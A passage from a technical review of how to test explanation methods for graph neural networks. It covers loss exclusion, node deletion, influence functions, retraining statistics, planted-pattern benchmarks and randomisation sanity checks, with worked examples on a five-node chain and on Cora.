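The pseudocode can cause problems for anyone who adapts it. It starts from a copy of the model, and if that copy keeps its trained weights, the excluded label has already influenced them. Each time it finds an influential node, it also raises the accuracy that the next node must match, so the result depends on the order of the nodes. When Ko builds new training sets, the code fills the test set with the first nodes outside the training set, so changing the training set can also change the test set.

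### What stays in the graph

An excluded node still takes part in message passing, like any unlabelled node. Its features reach nearby labelled nodes that remain in the loss, and so influence the new weights. They also reach nearby test nodes when the new network makes its predictions. *JuryGCN* (Kang, Zhou and Tong, 2022) notes this limitation in its own method, which estimates uncertainty by leaving out a node's loss. If that node is close to another training node, any noise in its features still spreads to its neighbours.

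### Four kinds of node

A small invented graph shows what exclusion can detect. Five nodes form a chain:

B – target – A – D – C

Each node has a single feature: 9 for B, 0 for the target, −3 for A, 6 for D and −2 for C. The network has one layer, which averages a node's feature with those of its direct neighbours and multiplies the average by a single learned weight $w$. The sign of the output gives the predicted class, +1 or −1. Only A (class −1) and C (class +1) have labels.

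The averages are (9 + 0 − 3)/3 = 2 for the target, (0 − 3 + 6)/3 = 1 for A and (6 − 2)/2 = 2 for C. To keep the calculation short, training minimises the squared difference between output and label, which gives

$$w = \frac{1 \times (-1) + 2 \times 1}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.2 .$$

The output for the target is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the network predicts class +1. The table shows how this output changes when a tester intervenes on one node. In the first column of results, the weight stays at 0.2, and in the other two the tester retrains the network.

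| Node | Feature set to 0, no retraining | Excluded from the loss | Deleted from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: labelled, one step away | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| B: unlabelled, one step away | **−0.2** | 0.4 | **−0.3** |
| C: labelled, out of reach | 0.4 | **−2.0** | **−2.0** |
| D: unlabelled, out of reach | 0.4 | 0.4 | **−0.16** |

Bold numbers mark a change of class. B determines the predicted class, because removing its feature makes the target's average negative. Excluding B from the loss changes nothing, because B has no term in it. With the same starting weights and settings, the retrained network would be identical to the original.

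C is three steps from the target, so a one-layer network cannot pass C's feature to it. But C's label makes the weight positive. When only A's label remains, the weight becomes −1 and the prediction flips.

Node A's feature lowers the target's average, and its label lowers the weight. Excluding A from the training loss removes only the label's effect.

D is out of the target's reach, so it can affect the target only through training. Although D has no label, its feature enters the averages of both labelled nodes, so deleting it changes the weight to −0.08. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024), which presents a method for estimating the value of a graph's nodes as training data, starts from the same observation. Unlabelled nodes contribute by changing the representations of labelled nodes, which also contribute through their labels and by changing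 each other's representations.

### Label influence and input importance

The exclusion column measures label influence, the effect of a node's label on the learned weights. Most GNN explainers score input importance, which is closer to the first column of results. GNNExplainer by Ying and colleagues, for instance, searches only the target's computation graph, the part of the graph whose messages can reach the target. *A graph neural network-based interpretable framework*, which applies GNNExplainer to fragile regions of DNA, justifies this restriction on the grounds that the structure and features in the computation graph fully determine a trained network's prediction. Such an explainer cannot include C in its explanation of the target, and including C would be an error.

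*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) defines a gradient version of input importance. The influence of node $y$ on node $x$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in

$$\frac{\partial h_x^{(k)}}{\partial h_y^{(0)}},$$

where $h_y^{(0)}$ are the input features of $y$ and $h_x^{(k)}$ is the representation of $x$ after the last layer. In the worked graph, this is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 for A and B and zero for C and D. The paper relates the definition to influence functions in statistics, which measure something else, namely the effect of a training example on the learned weights.

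*Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation* (2020) uses the term "label influence" differently, for label propagation, an older method in which labels spread along the edges. It proves that a node with high label influence in this sense also tends to have high feature influence on the same target. That result does not hold for influence through learned weights, because C has no feature influence on the target but its label reverses the prediction.

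If a tester used loss exclusion to check explanations of the target's prediction, an explainer that correctly named B would therefore get no credit, and one that named C would get the best result. Adding up scores over many test predictions reduces this problem but does not remove it. C may rank high in the total because its features help to classify other test nodes nearby. The test then checks whether nodes with useful features also have useful labels. That may be true in a particular graph, but an explainer can be faithful even if it is not.

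### How node deletion differs from loss exclusion

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) separate the two effects mathematically in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*. (This is Zizhang Chen, not the Chen of the mortality model.) Explainers such as GNNExplainer keep the weights fixed, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues aim to estimate, without retraining, what the weights would have been if a node had never been in the graph.

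They use Simple Graph Convolution, a GNN without nonlinear functions between its layers. It mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours $k$ times before training, which gives every node a fixed row of numbers $z_i$, and then fits a logistic regression to the rows of the labelled nodes. Excluding a node from the loss removes its row from the regression. Deleting the node from the graph also changes the rows of nearby labelled nodes.

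For small changes, the effect of deleting node $i$ on the weights is approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{|T|}\,H^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{1}[i \in T]\;\nabla \ell(z_i, y_i)}_{\text{lost loss term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \in T,\; j \ne i} \big(\nabla \ell(z_j + \delta_j, y_j) - \nabla \ell(z_j, y_j)\big)}_{\text{lost edges}}\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which a node's loss rises fastest as the weights change. At the end of training, the gradients of all labelled nodes sum to zero. The first part is the gradient of node $i$, which disappears with its loss term. The factor $\mathbb{1}[i \in T]$ is 1 for labelled training nodes and 0 for all others, so the first part is zero for an unlabelled node. The second part adds up the changes in the other labelled nodes' gradients when their rows shift by $\delta_j$. These rows shift because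 node $i$ no longer sends them messages and their numbers of links may have changed. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and converts the resulting imbalance in the gradients into a change in the weights.

Chen and colleagues print the first part with a minus sign, but the worked graph shows that it needs a plus. At $w = 0.2$, the gradient of C's squared error is 2 × 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −2.4, and the curvature of the average loss is 5. With two labelled nodes, the estimated change from dropping C is −2.4/(2 × 5) = −0.24, which lowers the weight to −0.04. The direction is right, but the estimate is far from the true new weight of −1 because C is half of the labelled data and the curvature still includes C. Dropping one of Cora's 140 labelled nodes is a much smaller change.

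For D, the first part is zero and the second gives an estimated weight of −0.15, compared with a true value of −0.08. For B, both parts are zero because B has no label and no labelled neighbour.

Chen and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on three citation graphs, Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer. They removed whole nodes, single edges, or only a node's loss term while leaving all other representations intact. The last is a loss-exclusion test with one node at a time. The rank correlations between estimated and actual changes in the loss on validation nodes ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the formula works for a model as simple as theirs, where a tester could use it to avoid most of the retraining.

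*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) also describes node removal as dropping the node from the loss and setting the weights of all its edges to zero. However, the formula covers only changes in the learned weights. It gives zero for B, even though deleting B flips the prediction in the table.

The missing effect occurs when the network makes its prediction. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, point out this gap in the method of Chen and colleagues and add a term for it. If $f(\theta, G)$ is any measure of the network's output, with weights $\theta$ and graph $G$, the effect of a small change $\epsilon$ in an edge is

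$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial G}\,\frac{dG}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{new messages}} .$$

On Cora, Heo and colleagues found that the two terms for deleting an edge were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so neither can replace the other. Deleting a node removes all its edges, so it should have both effects too. *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (2022) makes the corresponding distinction for nodes. A training node affects all test nodes through the weights, and it also affects nearby test nodes through the messages it sends them.

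Deleting a labelled node has three effects: its label no longer contributes to the training loss, its messages no longer reach other labelled nodes during training, and its messages no longer reach test nodes afterwards. Excluding the node from the loss produces only the first effect, but an explainer that scores input importance is meant to measure the third.

The estimates are also less reliable for ordinary networks. With a four-layer graph convolutional network on Cora, Heo and colleagues found that the earlier type of estimate correlated at only 0.09 and 0.14 with the actual effects of deleting edges on two properties of the network's representations. Their own estimates correlated at up to 0.95, but they checked these against a specially fine-tuned network rather than a fully retrained one. For deep networks, testers still have to retrain to find the effect of withholding labels.

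### Scoring the new network on the excluded nodes

A variant of the test measures how well the new network classifies the excluded nodes themselves. This is possible because they are still in the graph. Kang and colleagues use the error on a left-out node to construct confidence intervals for other predictions. Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, use the variant to find labels that a network has memorised. Their score for node $v$ with label $y$ is

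$$\mathcal{M}(v) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\Pr(f(v) = y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[\Pr(g(v) = y)\big],$$

where the networks $f$ trained with the node's label and the networks $g$ without it. If the average probability of the correct class is 0.95 with the label and 0.30 without it, the score is 0.65. Jamadandi and colleagues count a node as memorised if its score exceeds 0.5.

Retraining once per node would take too long, so they exclude a quarter of the training nodes at once. They randomly divide the training nodes into a shared half and two quarters. Networks $f$ and $g$ both train on the shared half, and each also trains on a different quarter, so both have the same number of labels. However, a node's score then also depends on the other labels that differ between the two networks.

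With a graph convolutional network, the share of memorised nodes was 9.7% on Cora and 52.9% on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages. Cora's links mostly connect papers of the same class, so a network can often infer a missing label from the neighbours. In Chameleon, linked pages often belong to different classes. The pattern held in artificial graphs with Cora's features, where the share fell from 84% when no links connected nodes of the same class to zero when all links did.

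The variant measures something narrower than accuracy on a fixed test set. A high score means that the network could not classify a node correctly without training on that node's own label, which is typical of unusual nodes. It does not show that the label helped with any other prediction, let alone that the node's features did.

### Explanations that name training examples

Loss exclusion does suit one kind of explanation, a list of the training examples that influenced a prediction. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation metrics includes retraining tests for such explanations. In one, by Guo and colleagues (2020), the tester removes the listed examples, retrains the network, and measures how much the loss on the explained prediction changes. The explanation scores better if the change is larger. The loss should rise if the examples were helpful and fall if they were misleading.

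Removing a photograph from the training set removes both its pixels and its label. On a graph, the tester has to decide whether the explanation is about a node's label or the whole node. If the explanation claims that the network learned something from the label, excluding the node from the loss tests that claim. In the worked graph, "the label of C is responsible" is a correct explanation of this type, and the test confirms it. If the explanation is about the whole node, the tester has to delete the node, and any change may then come from lost messages.

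Krishnan and Wu (2017) test the opposite direction. They keep the labels of the examples the explanation names, flip all the other labels at random, and retrain. If the explanation is complete, the prediction should stay stable. The test also works on a graph without disturbing any messages. Keeping C's label and flipping A's moves the target's output from 0.4 to 1.2 without changing the class. Keeping A's label and flipping C's gives −1.2, which changes the class, so an explanation that named only A would fail.

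An explanation of a single prediction should be checked by measuring the loss or probability for that prediction. Test accuracy is too coarse, because withholding a label can lower the probability of the target's class from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing any predicted class. Accuracy on a fixed test set is appropriate when the claim is general, for example that certain labelled papers matter most to the network's performance on Cora.

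## Evidence on loss exclusion and its limits

No published study appears to have used loss exclusion to validate a GNN explainer, and the only direct evidence comes from one small student project. The closest retraining test, by Funke and colleagues, removes words from the node features but keeps every label in the loss. Most studies that withhold labels belong to training data attribution, which examines how individual training examples change a model. Most of what researchers know about the reliability of a loss-exclusion test comes from that field.

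### A student project on Cora

Ko ran the nearest thing to a loss-exclusion test during an internship in 2022. Ko trained GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines a node's own features with a summary of its neighbours' features, on Cora, which has 140 training nodes. The procedure from the previous section, which counts a node as influential if accuracy does not fall without it, was repeated for several passes. Ko then built three smaller training sets. The first left out every node found influential in any pass, the second left out those found more than once, and the third left out only those found in every pass. None of the three sets improved accuracy significantly.

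Ko then chose new training nodes by their position in the graph, for example the 20 nodes in each class with the most links (the highest degree). Choosing by degree worked better than choosing by betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Results were best when the number of labels was also proportional to class size. The standard mask has 20 labels per class. A proportional mask would have about 42 for the largest class, which contains 818 of the 2,708 papers, and 11 for a class of 217.

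Ko gives no accuracy figures, so the size of these gains is unknown. The test nodes could also change along with the training nodes, and the project did not use an explainer. At most, it shows that the make-up of the label set can matter more than which nodes such a search selects.

The search itself could explain why leaving out the influential nodes did not help. Each influential node raises the threshold for the next one. Suppose that no node mattered at all and accuracy varied only because of random starting weights. A node would then count as influential whenever its run was the best so far, including the run on the full training set. Ignoring ties, the first node has a 1 in 2 chance of this, the second 1 in 3, and the last 1 in 141. The expected number of influential nodes in one pass is

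$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{141} \approx 4.5 .$$

Repeating the search does not solve the problem if every pass takes the nodes in the same order. In five passes, the first node would have an 81% probability of being labeled influential at least twice, and the last node 0.05%. A fixed threshold would remove the effect of order, but on average half the nodes would then meet it by chance.

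### Sampling error and training noise

Accuracy on a test set is an estimate of accuracy on nodes in general. With 1,000 test nodes and an accuracy of 81%, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. If two networks had separate test sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.8 points.

Testing both networks on the same nodes reduces this error, because nodes that both classify correctly or both get wrong cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of nodes that only the first network classifies correctly, $c$ the number that only the second does, and $n$ the number of test nodes. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

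$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With $b = 25$ and $c = 15$, the difference is 1 point and the standard error is 0.6 points, so even this result could easily be chance. The formula also treats the test nodes as independent, but papers that cite each other are often misclassified together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Excluding nodes can have just as small an effect. When Chen and colleagues removed a random 5% of Cora's training nodes (seven labels), the accuracy of a graph convolutional network fell from 81.1% to 80.4%.

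Training noise adds to sampling error. Heo and colleagues report 81.0% accuracy for a graph convolutional network on Cora, with a spread of 0.3 points between runs. Chen and colleagues list a spread of 1.1 points for a graph isomorphism network and zero for Simple Graph Convolution, because the latter's loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting weights.

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points and a tester averages $r$ runs with a label and $r$ without it, the standard error of the difference is $0.3\sqrt{2/r}$. If excluding one label changes accuracy by 0.1 points, or one test node in 1,000, the tester needs 72 runs with the label and 72 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing all 140 labels this way would require training more than 10,000 networks.

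Pairing the runs can reduce that number. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for language models, trained once on the full data and once without each of 50 examples, then repeated this for 50 random seeds, making 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. For each seed, the runs with and without an example had the same starting weights and the same order of training data. If the accuracies of paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $1 - \rho$ times what it would be for unpaired runs. With $\rho = 0.75$, 18 pairs would replace the 72 runs on each side. The tester has to measure $\rho$, however, because a small change early in training can grow until the two runs have little in common.

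Starting weights are probably the most important thing to keep the same between paired runs. In image experiments, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that starting weights caused more variation in influence scores than batch composition did. Networks on Cora usually process the whole graph at every step, so there are no batches to vary. Paired runs should also share the random choices made by dropout, which switches off parts of a network during training.

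A tester who reports only accuracy averaged over seeds may still miss a label's effect on how much runs vary. In a small regression task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), removing one training example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. *f-INE* (2025) also finds that influence scores are inconsistent across seeds, and it treats influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness.

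An explanation usually concerns one trained network, but an average over seeds describes the training procedure. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction and studies a single model by fixing all the randomness in training, so that the outputs change only when the weighting of the training data changes. To find out how a label affected the original network, a tester should therefore include a retraining run with that network's seed.

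### Matching the random controls

Excluding nodes leaves fewer labels and can unbalance the classes. If an explainer's top 14 labelled papers on Cora all belong to one class, that class keeps six labels while the others keep 20. A random set of 14 takes an average of two from each class. Accuracy could fall further with the explainer's set than with the random one simply because one class has become hard to learn.

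Chen and colleagues showed how large the differences between exclusion sets can be. They removed training nodes at random, by degree (highest first), or by their own estimate of each node's influence, then trained graph convolutional networks on the rest. The table shows test accuracy averaged over 25 runs.

| Training nodes removed | Cora: random | Cora: degree | Cora: estimated influence | Pubmed: random | Pubmed: degree | Pubmed: estimated influence |
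|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 5% | 80.4% | 80.3% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 59.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| 15% | 80.2% | 79.0% | 57.9% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

On Cora, removing the 21 nodes with the highest estimated influence lowered accuracy by 23 points, compared with less than one point for 21 random nodes. The ranking estimates the effect of deleting a node together with its edges, so this is not a clean test of loss exclusion. The controls also do not match the classes of the removed nodes. If all 20 labels of the largest class were among the 21, the network could no longer learn that class. The class contains 30% of the papers, so at 81% accuracy this alone would lower accuracy by up to about 24 points. The fall in accuracy may therefore reflect the loss of one or two classes rather than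 the special value of individual nodes.

A node's degree also matters. Removing 10% of the nodes from Cora by degree lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than removing them at random, although there was no difference on Pubmed. A node with many links can affect many predictions, so its importance scores tend to add up to a high total. An explainer could then beat random exclusion just because its totals correlate with degree.

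A better control replaces each excluded node with a random one of the same class and similar degree. The tester can draw 99 such sets and retrain without each one. If the explainer's choice is no better than a matched random choice, its set has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the lowest accuracy of all 100. It is also useful to compare the explainer with a ranking of the labelled nodes by degree alone, because an explainer that cannot beat this ranking adds nothing beyond a count of links.

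Cora has too few labels for close matching when the excluded set is large. If the explainer's set contains ten of a class's 20 labels, ten labels drawn at random from the same class will include five of them on average, so the two sets will have similar effects even if the explainer is right. Matching within narrow degree bands increases the overlap. Small sets avoid this problem but have small effects, which need more runs to detect.

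Loss exclusion also needs a control for the sign of an effect, because some labels help and others harm, and excluding both kinds together can leave accuracy unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes an evaluation that removes the top and bottom 10% of examples by signed influence, then compares the results with those from removing random examples and examples with scores near zero. This design would not transfer directly to an ordinary explainer, because a negative importance score means a node's features count against a prediction, not that its label is harmful.

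### Similar labels as substitutes

Excluding one label at a time can make every label look unimportant. If several labelled papers come from the same subfield, the network can learn the subfield's vocabulary from any of them. Features can be redundant in the same way. *Integrated Influence* (2025) criticises leave-one-out methods for this reason. Removing an example takes away only its unique information, while the information it shares with similar examples stays in the training data.

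The chain of five nodes from the previous section shows the effect if C, the labelled node out of the target's reach, has a copy in a separate part of the graph. Both have class +1 and an average of 2, while the other labelled node, A, has class −1 and an average of 1. The learned weight is now

$$w = \frac{1\times(-1) + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1}{1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = \frac13 .$$

| Labels excluded | Learned weight | Output for the target |
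|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The copy of C | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Each exclusion on its own lowers the output by 0.27 and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Together they lower it by 2.67, five times the sum of the separate effects, and change the predicted class. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) likewise report that related examples can have a much larger effect as a group than the sum of their individual effects.

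A single-node test that finds no effect is weak evidence against an explainer, particularly in a graph where similar papers cite one another. A tester should therefore exclude an explainer's top nodes together, and preferably try several group sizes. The result does not show which nodes in the group mattered. Testing every combination is impractical, since Cora's 140 training nodes already form 9,730 pairs.

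### Influence functions as a cheaper estimate

The leave-one-out influence of a training node is the change in some measurement when a tester retrains without that node. For the loss $\ell_t$ on a test node $t$, it is

$$\ell_t(\hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell_t(\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the original weights and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the weights after training without node $i$. A positive value means that the node helped, because the loss is higher without it.

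An influence function estimates the result from the original network alone. The part of the previous section's formula that covers the lost loss term already estimates the change in the weights. Multiplying it by the gradient of the test loss gives the approximate change in that loss:

$$\ell_t(\hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell_t(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{|T|}\,\nabla\ell_t^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i .$$

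Here $\nabla\ell_i$ and $\nabla\ell_t$ are the gradients of the excluded node's loss and the test node's loss, and $H$ is again the curvature matrix of the training loss. Summing the estimates over all test nodes gives the estimated effect on the total test loss. This loss depends on the predicted probabilities, so it can change even when every predicted class stays the same.

This plain formula fits loss exclusion better than node deletion, because deleting a node also changes the messages that other nodes receive. *GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term for the affected neighbours. Its method is for graph unlearning, which means removing all trace of some data from a trained network.

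The approximation can still fail when the weights change a lot. In the example with two copies of C, the same approach predicts that excluding one copy lowers the target's output by 0.15, but the true drop is 0.27. Adding the estimates for both copies gives an output of about 0.37 and no change of class, whereas retraining gives an output of −2.

For networks whose loss has more than one minimum, Heo and colleagues list three causes of error from earlier research. Starting weights can affect the result of retraining more than the missing data does. The calculation usually needs an added constant to make $H$ invertible, which changes the problem it solves. The formula also assumes training has fully converged, but practitioners often stop early. Even for Simple Graph Convolution, where Chen and colleagues found high agreement with retraining, their estimates for removed edges became less accurate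 as they weakened the penalty on large weights.

The most relevant recent results come from *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*. The paper compares the predicted change in validation loss from deleting training nodes with the change after deleting those nodes and their edges and retraining from scratch. The prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its individual nodes. Each correlation is based on 100 random sets of nodes.

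| Nodes deleted together | Correlation between predicted and actual change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.76 |

In further single-node tests, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 across runs. This is much higher than the near-zero correlations Heo and colleagues found for an earlier estimate, but they tested edge deletions in a four-layer network, while the DeGLIF experiments normally used networks with a single hidden layer.

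The stable correlations for large groups do not show that the predictions are the right size, because correlation would stay the same if every prediction were five times too small. The correlations also may not hold for an explainer's top nodes, which may well be similar to one another, whereas random groups seldom consist mainly of close substitutes. Retraining is still necessary to measure the effect of a group of close substitutes.

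Influence estimates have helped find wrong labels. DeGLIF estimates how removing each training node would affect the loss on 50 nodes with trusted labels. If the estimated drop in total loss exceeds a set threshold, DeGLIF changes the node's label to the most likely other class. When half of Cora's training labels were randomly made wrong, accuracy was 80.5% with DeGLIF and 59.1% with an ordinary graph convolutional network. Part of the gain may come from the 50 trusted labels, which the ordinary network did not use. The result supports using influence functions to study labels, but it does not test explainers that score node features.

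The computing time the estimate saves depends on the network. The number of operations needed to calculate and invert $H$ exactly grows with the cube of the number of weights, although one inversion serves all the training nodes. A two-layer network with 16 hidden units has about 23,000 weights on Cora, so $H$ has more than 500 million entries. Such a network trains in seconds, so retraining it 140 times is practical. Larger networks take longer to retrain, but their $H$ is too large to invert exactly, and the DeGLIF paper cites several studies that found the usual approximations inaccurate.

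## Tests with a known answer and other checks

An explainer may do badly in a retraining test because the explainer is poor or because the test is flawed. A tester can investigate which by running the test on data with a planted answer, as Hooker and colleagues did for ROAR with artificial features and Amara and colleagues did for GInX-Eval with artificial graphs. Testers can also use planted answers to score an explainer directly. Other checks require neither planted answers nor retraining without the important features, but they have their own weaknesses.

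### Patterns planted in a graph

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, present GraphXAI, a software library for testing GNN explainers. It includes ShapeGGen, which generates an artificial graph together with an answer for every node:

1. Create many small subgraphs, each around a copy of a pattern such as a triangle or a house.
2. Connect them so that every node has at least one and at most $K$ copies in its immediate neighbourhood.
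3. Set each node's class to the number of copies in its neighbourhood, minus one.
4. Give each node some features that depend on its class and others that are random.
5. For each node, mark as important the copies within the network's reach and the informative features.

The standard graph has more than 10,000 nodes, two classes and 11 features, four of them informative. The accuracy of an explanation is its overlap with the answer, measured by the Jaccard index:

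$$J = \frac{\text{correctly named}}{\text{correctly named} + \text{wrongly named} + \text{missed}} .$$

If an explainer selects four nodes and three of them belong to a five-node house, the score is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. When several answers are equally valid, the score uses the one that best matches the explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that the known answer can correctly describe the data but not what the network uses. If more than one pattern identifies the class, the network may have learned a different one from the planted pattern. A network with low accuracy may not use the planted pattern either. In some older datasets, even a random choice of nodes or edges recovers the answer, so a high score is little evidence that an explanation is good.

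ShapeGGen is meant to avoid these problems, but a network can still predict a node's label in more than one way. The informative features depend on the node's class, so a network can use them instead of counting houses. An explainer that correctly ignored the houses would then get a low score. The paper's definition of the correct explanation for a three-layer network also includes houses up to three steps away, although only those in the node's immediate neighbourhood determine its class.

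In a comparison of eight explainers, SubgraphX did best on average, but none did well on every measure. For node features, plain gradients were the most faithful in a deletion test, but they beat a random choice by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Planted patterns can reveal whether a retraining test penalises correct explanations. To check the effect of redundancy, a tester could plant two patterns that each identify the class, train a network that can use only one of them, and see how the test scores an explanation that names the pattern the network uses. The same graphs could be used to check the loss-exclusion test, by withholding the labels of nodes in the planted house-shaped patterns while leaving the patterns in the graph. If accuracy fell no further than after withholding random labels, the test would have missed a correct explanation of what the network relies on.

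### A planted shortcut

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, plant a single feature in real graphs. Their explainer, GRAFT, ranks the features that matter most for each class. It selects ten varied nodes from the class, computes Integrated Gradients for each and averages the absolute scores. To test it, they add a binary feature $z$ to every node, with

$$P(z = 1 \mid \text{target class}) = 1 - \sigma, \qquad P(z = 1 \mid \text{other classes}) = \sigma,$$

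and train a new network. With $\sigma = 0.05$, 95% of the target class and 5% of all other nodes have the feature. If a seventh of the nodes belong to the target class, a node with the feature has a 76% chance of being one of them, so the network has a strong incentive to use it as a shortcut.

Sahoo and Mishra tested 11 combinations of dataset and network. GRAFT ranked the planted feature first for the target class in nine and second or third in the other two. On Cora, the feature stayed in the top 20 even when $\sigma$ was 0.4.

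However, they acknowledge that picking the most frequent features in the target class would also find the planted feature. They argue that GRAFT's gradients confirm that the network uses it, but this uses the explainer under test to establish the correct answer. Changing $z$ on the test nodes and counting how many predictions change would be more convincing. A tester could also train a second network on the same data with its weights for $z$ fixed at zero. A faithful explainer should rank $z$ high for the original network and give it no importance in the second, while a frequency count would rank it high for both. Unlike the published test, this comparison would expose explainers that describe the data instead of the model, which can score well under ROAR.

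Another test of GRAFT resembles keep and retrain. It compares a logistic regression trained on the features that GRAFT selected with one trained on the most frequent features of each class. GRAFT's features gave higher accuracy on five of ten datasets and lower on the other five. Like keep and retrain, this test provides little evidence of whether GRAFT is faithful to the original network.

Sahoo and Mishra also retrained the network with different random seeds and measured how much GRAFT's top 20 features overlapped. The average Jaccard index was 0.90 for a graph convolutional network on Cora, but 0.11 for a graph attention network on CiteSeer, or about four shared features out of 20. The seeds also changed the data split, and some of the instability may come from the explainer. Still, ROAR depends on networks trained in the same way relying on similar features, so these results are a reason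 to check that assumption for each dataset and type of network.

### Useless features and nodes

The opposite approach is to add something that should not matter. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, added 20% more features to Cora and PubMed, drawn from the same distribution as the existing ones but carrying no information. They trained new networks and counted how many added features appeared in the explanations of 50 test nodes. On Cora, this would add about 287 features to the original 1,433, so about one in six randomly chosen features would be noise. The explanations from GraphSVX, their Shapley-based explainer, included almost no added features, and generally fewer than those from GNNExplainer, LIME or SHAP. In a similar test with added nodes, GraphSVX again included almost none, but GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

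The count is a fair measure of error only if the network does not use the additions. Duval and Malliaros checked this for added nodes using the attention weights of a graph attention network. The average weight was 0.11 for added nodes and 0.15 for ordinary ones. They take the lower weight as confirmation that the network does not use the added nodes, but it is still almost three quarters of the ordinary weight, so an explanation that includes an added node may be correct.

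Networks can also learn to use random features, especially when there are few labels. If a random word occurs in exactly two of Cora's 140 labelled papers (20 per class), the chance that both belong to the same class is 19/139, or 14%. With hundreds of random words, some will seem to indicate a class, and the network may give them weight. Scrambling the added features after training and counting how many predictions change would show whether the network uses them.

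Redundancy among the real features does not distort the noise test, and the test uses no removal mask that could reveal the class. It can therefore provide evidence for an explainer that failed ROAR because of redundancy or a revealing mask. But it detects only explainers that rank useless inputs as important. It cannot show which of two informative features the network uses, and an explainer that ranked features by their correlation with the label, without using the network, would probably pass.

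### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Randomisation tests check whether an explanation depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare the importance maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it cannot describe what the network has learned. They also shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

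Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps, which looked much like the output of an edge filter, hardly changed when the weights were random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, points out that such explainers had done well on other measures. In ROAR, too, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random removal once Hooker and colleagues squared its scores, so an explainer can beat ROAR's random baseline and still fail a randomisation test.

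For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the test result depends on how the tester compares the maps. Both methods multiply by the pixel value (for Integrated Gradients, this holds when the baseline is black), so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. The table shows this for Gradient × Input on an invented four-pixel image.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
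| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Score, trained weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Score, random weights | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.78 when the signs are ignored and −1 when they are included. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference on real images. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several layers, and the correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

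*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested explainers that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. It also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and the gradients noisier. A map can therefore change only because it is noisier, and such a change is a weak reason to trust the explainer.

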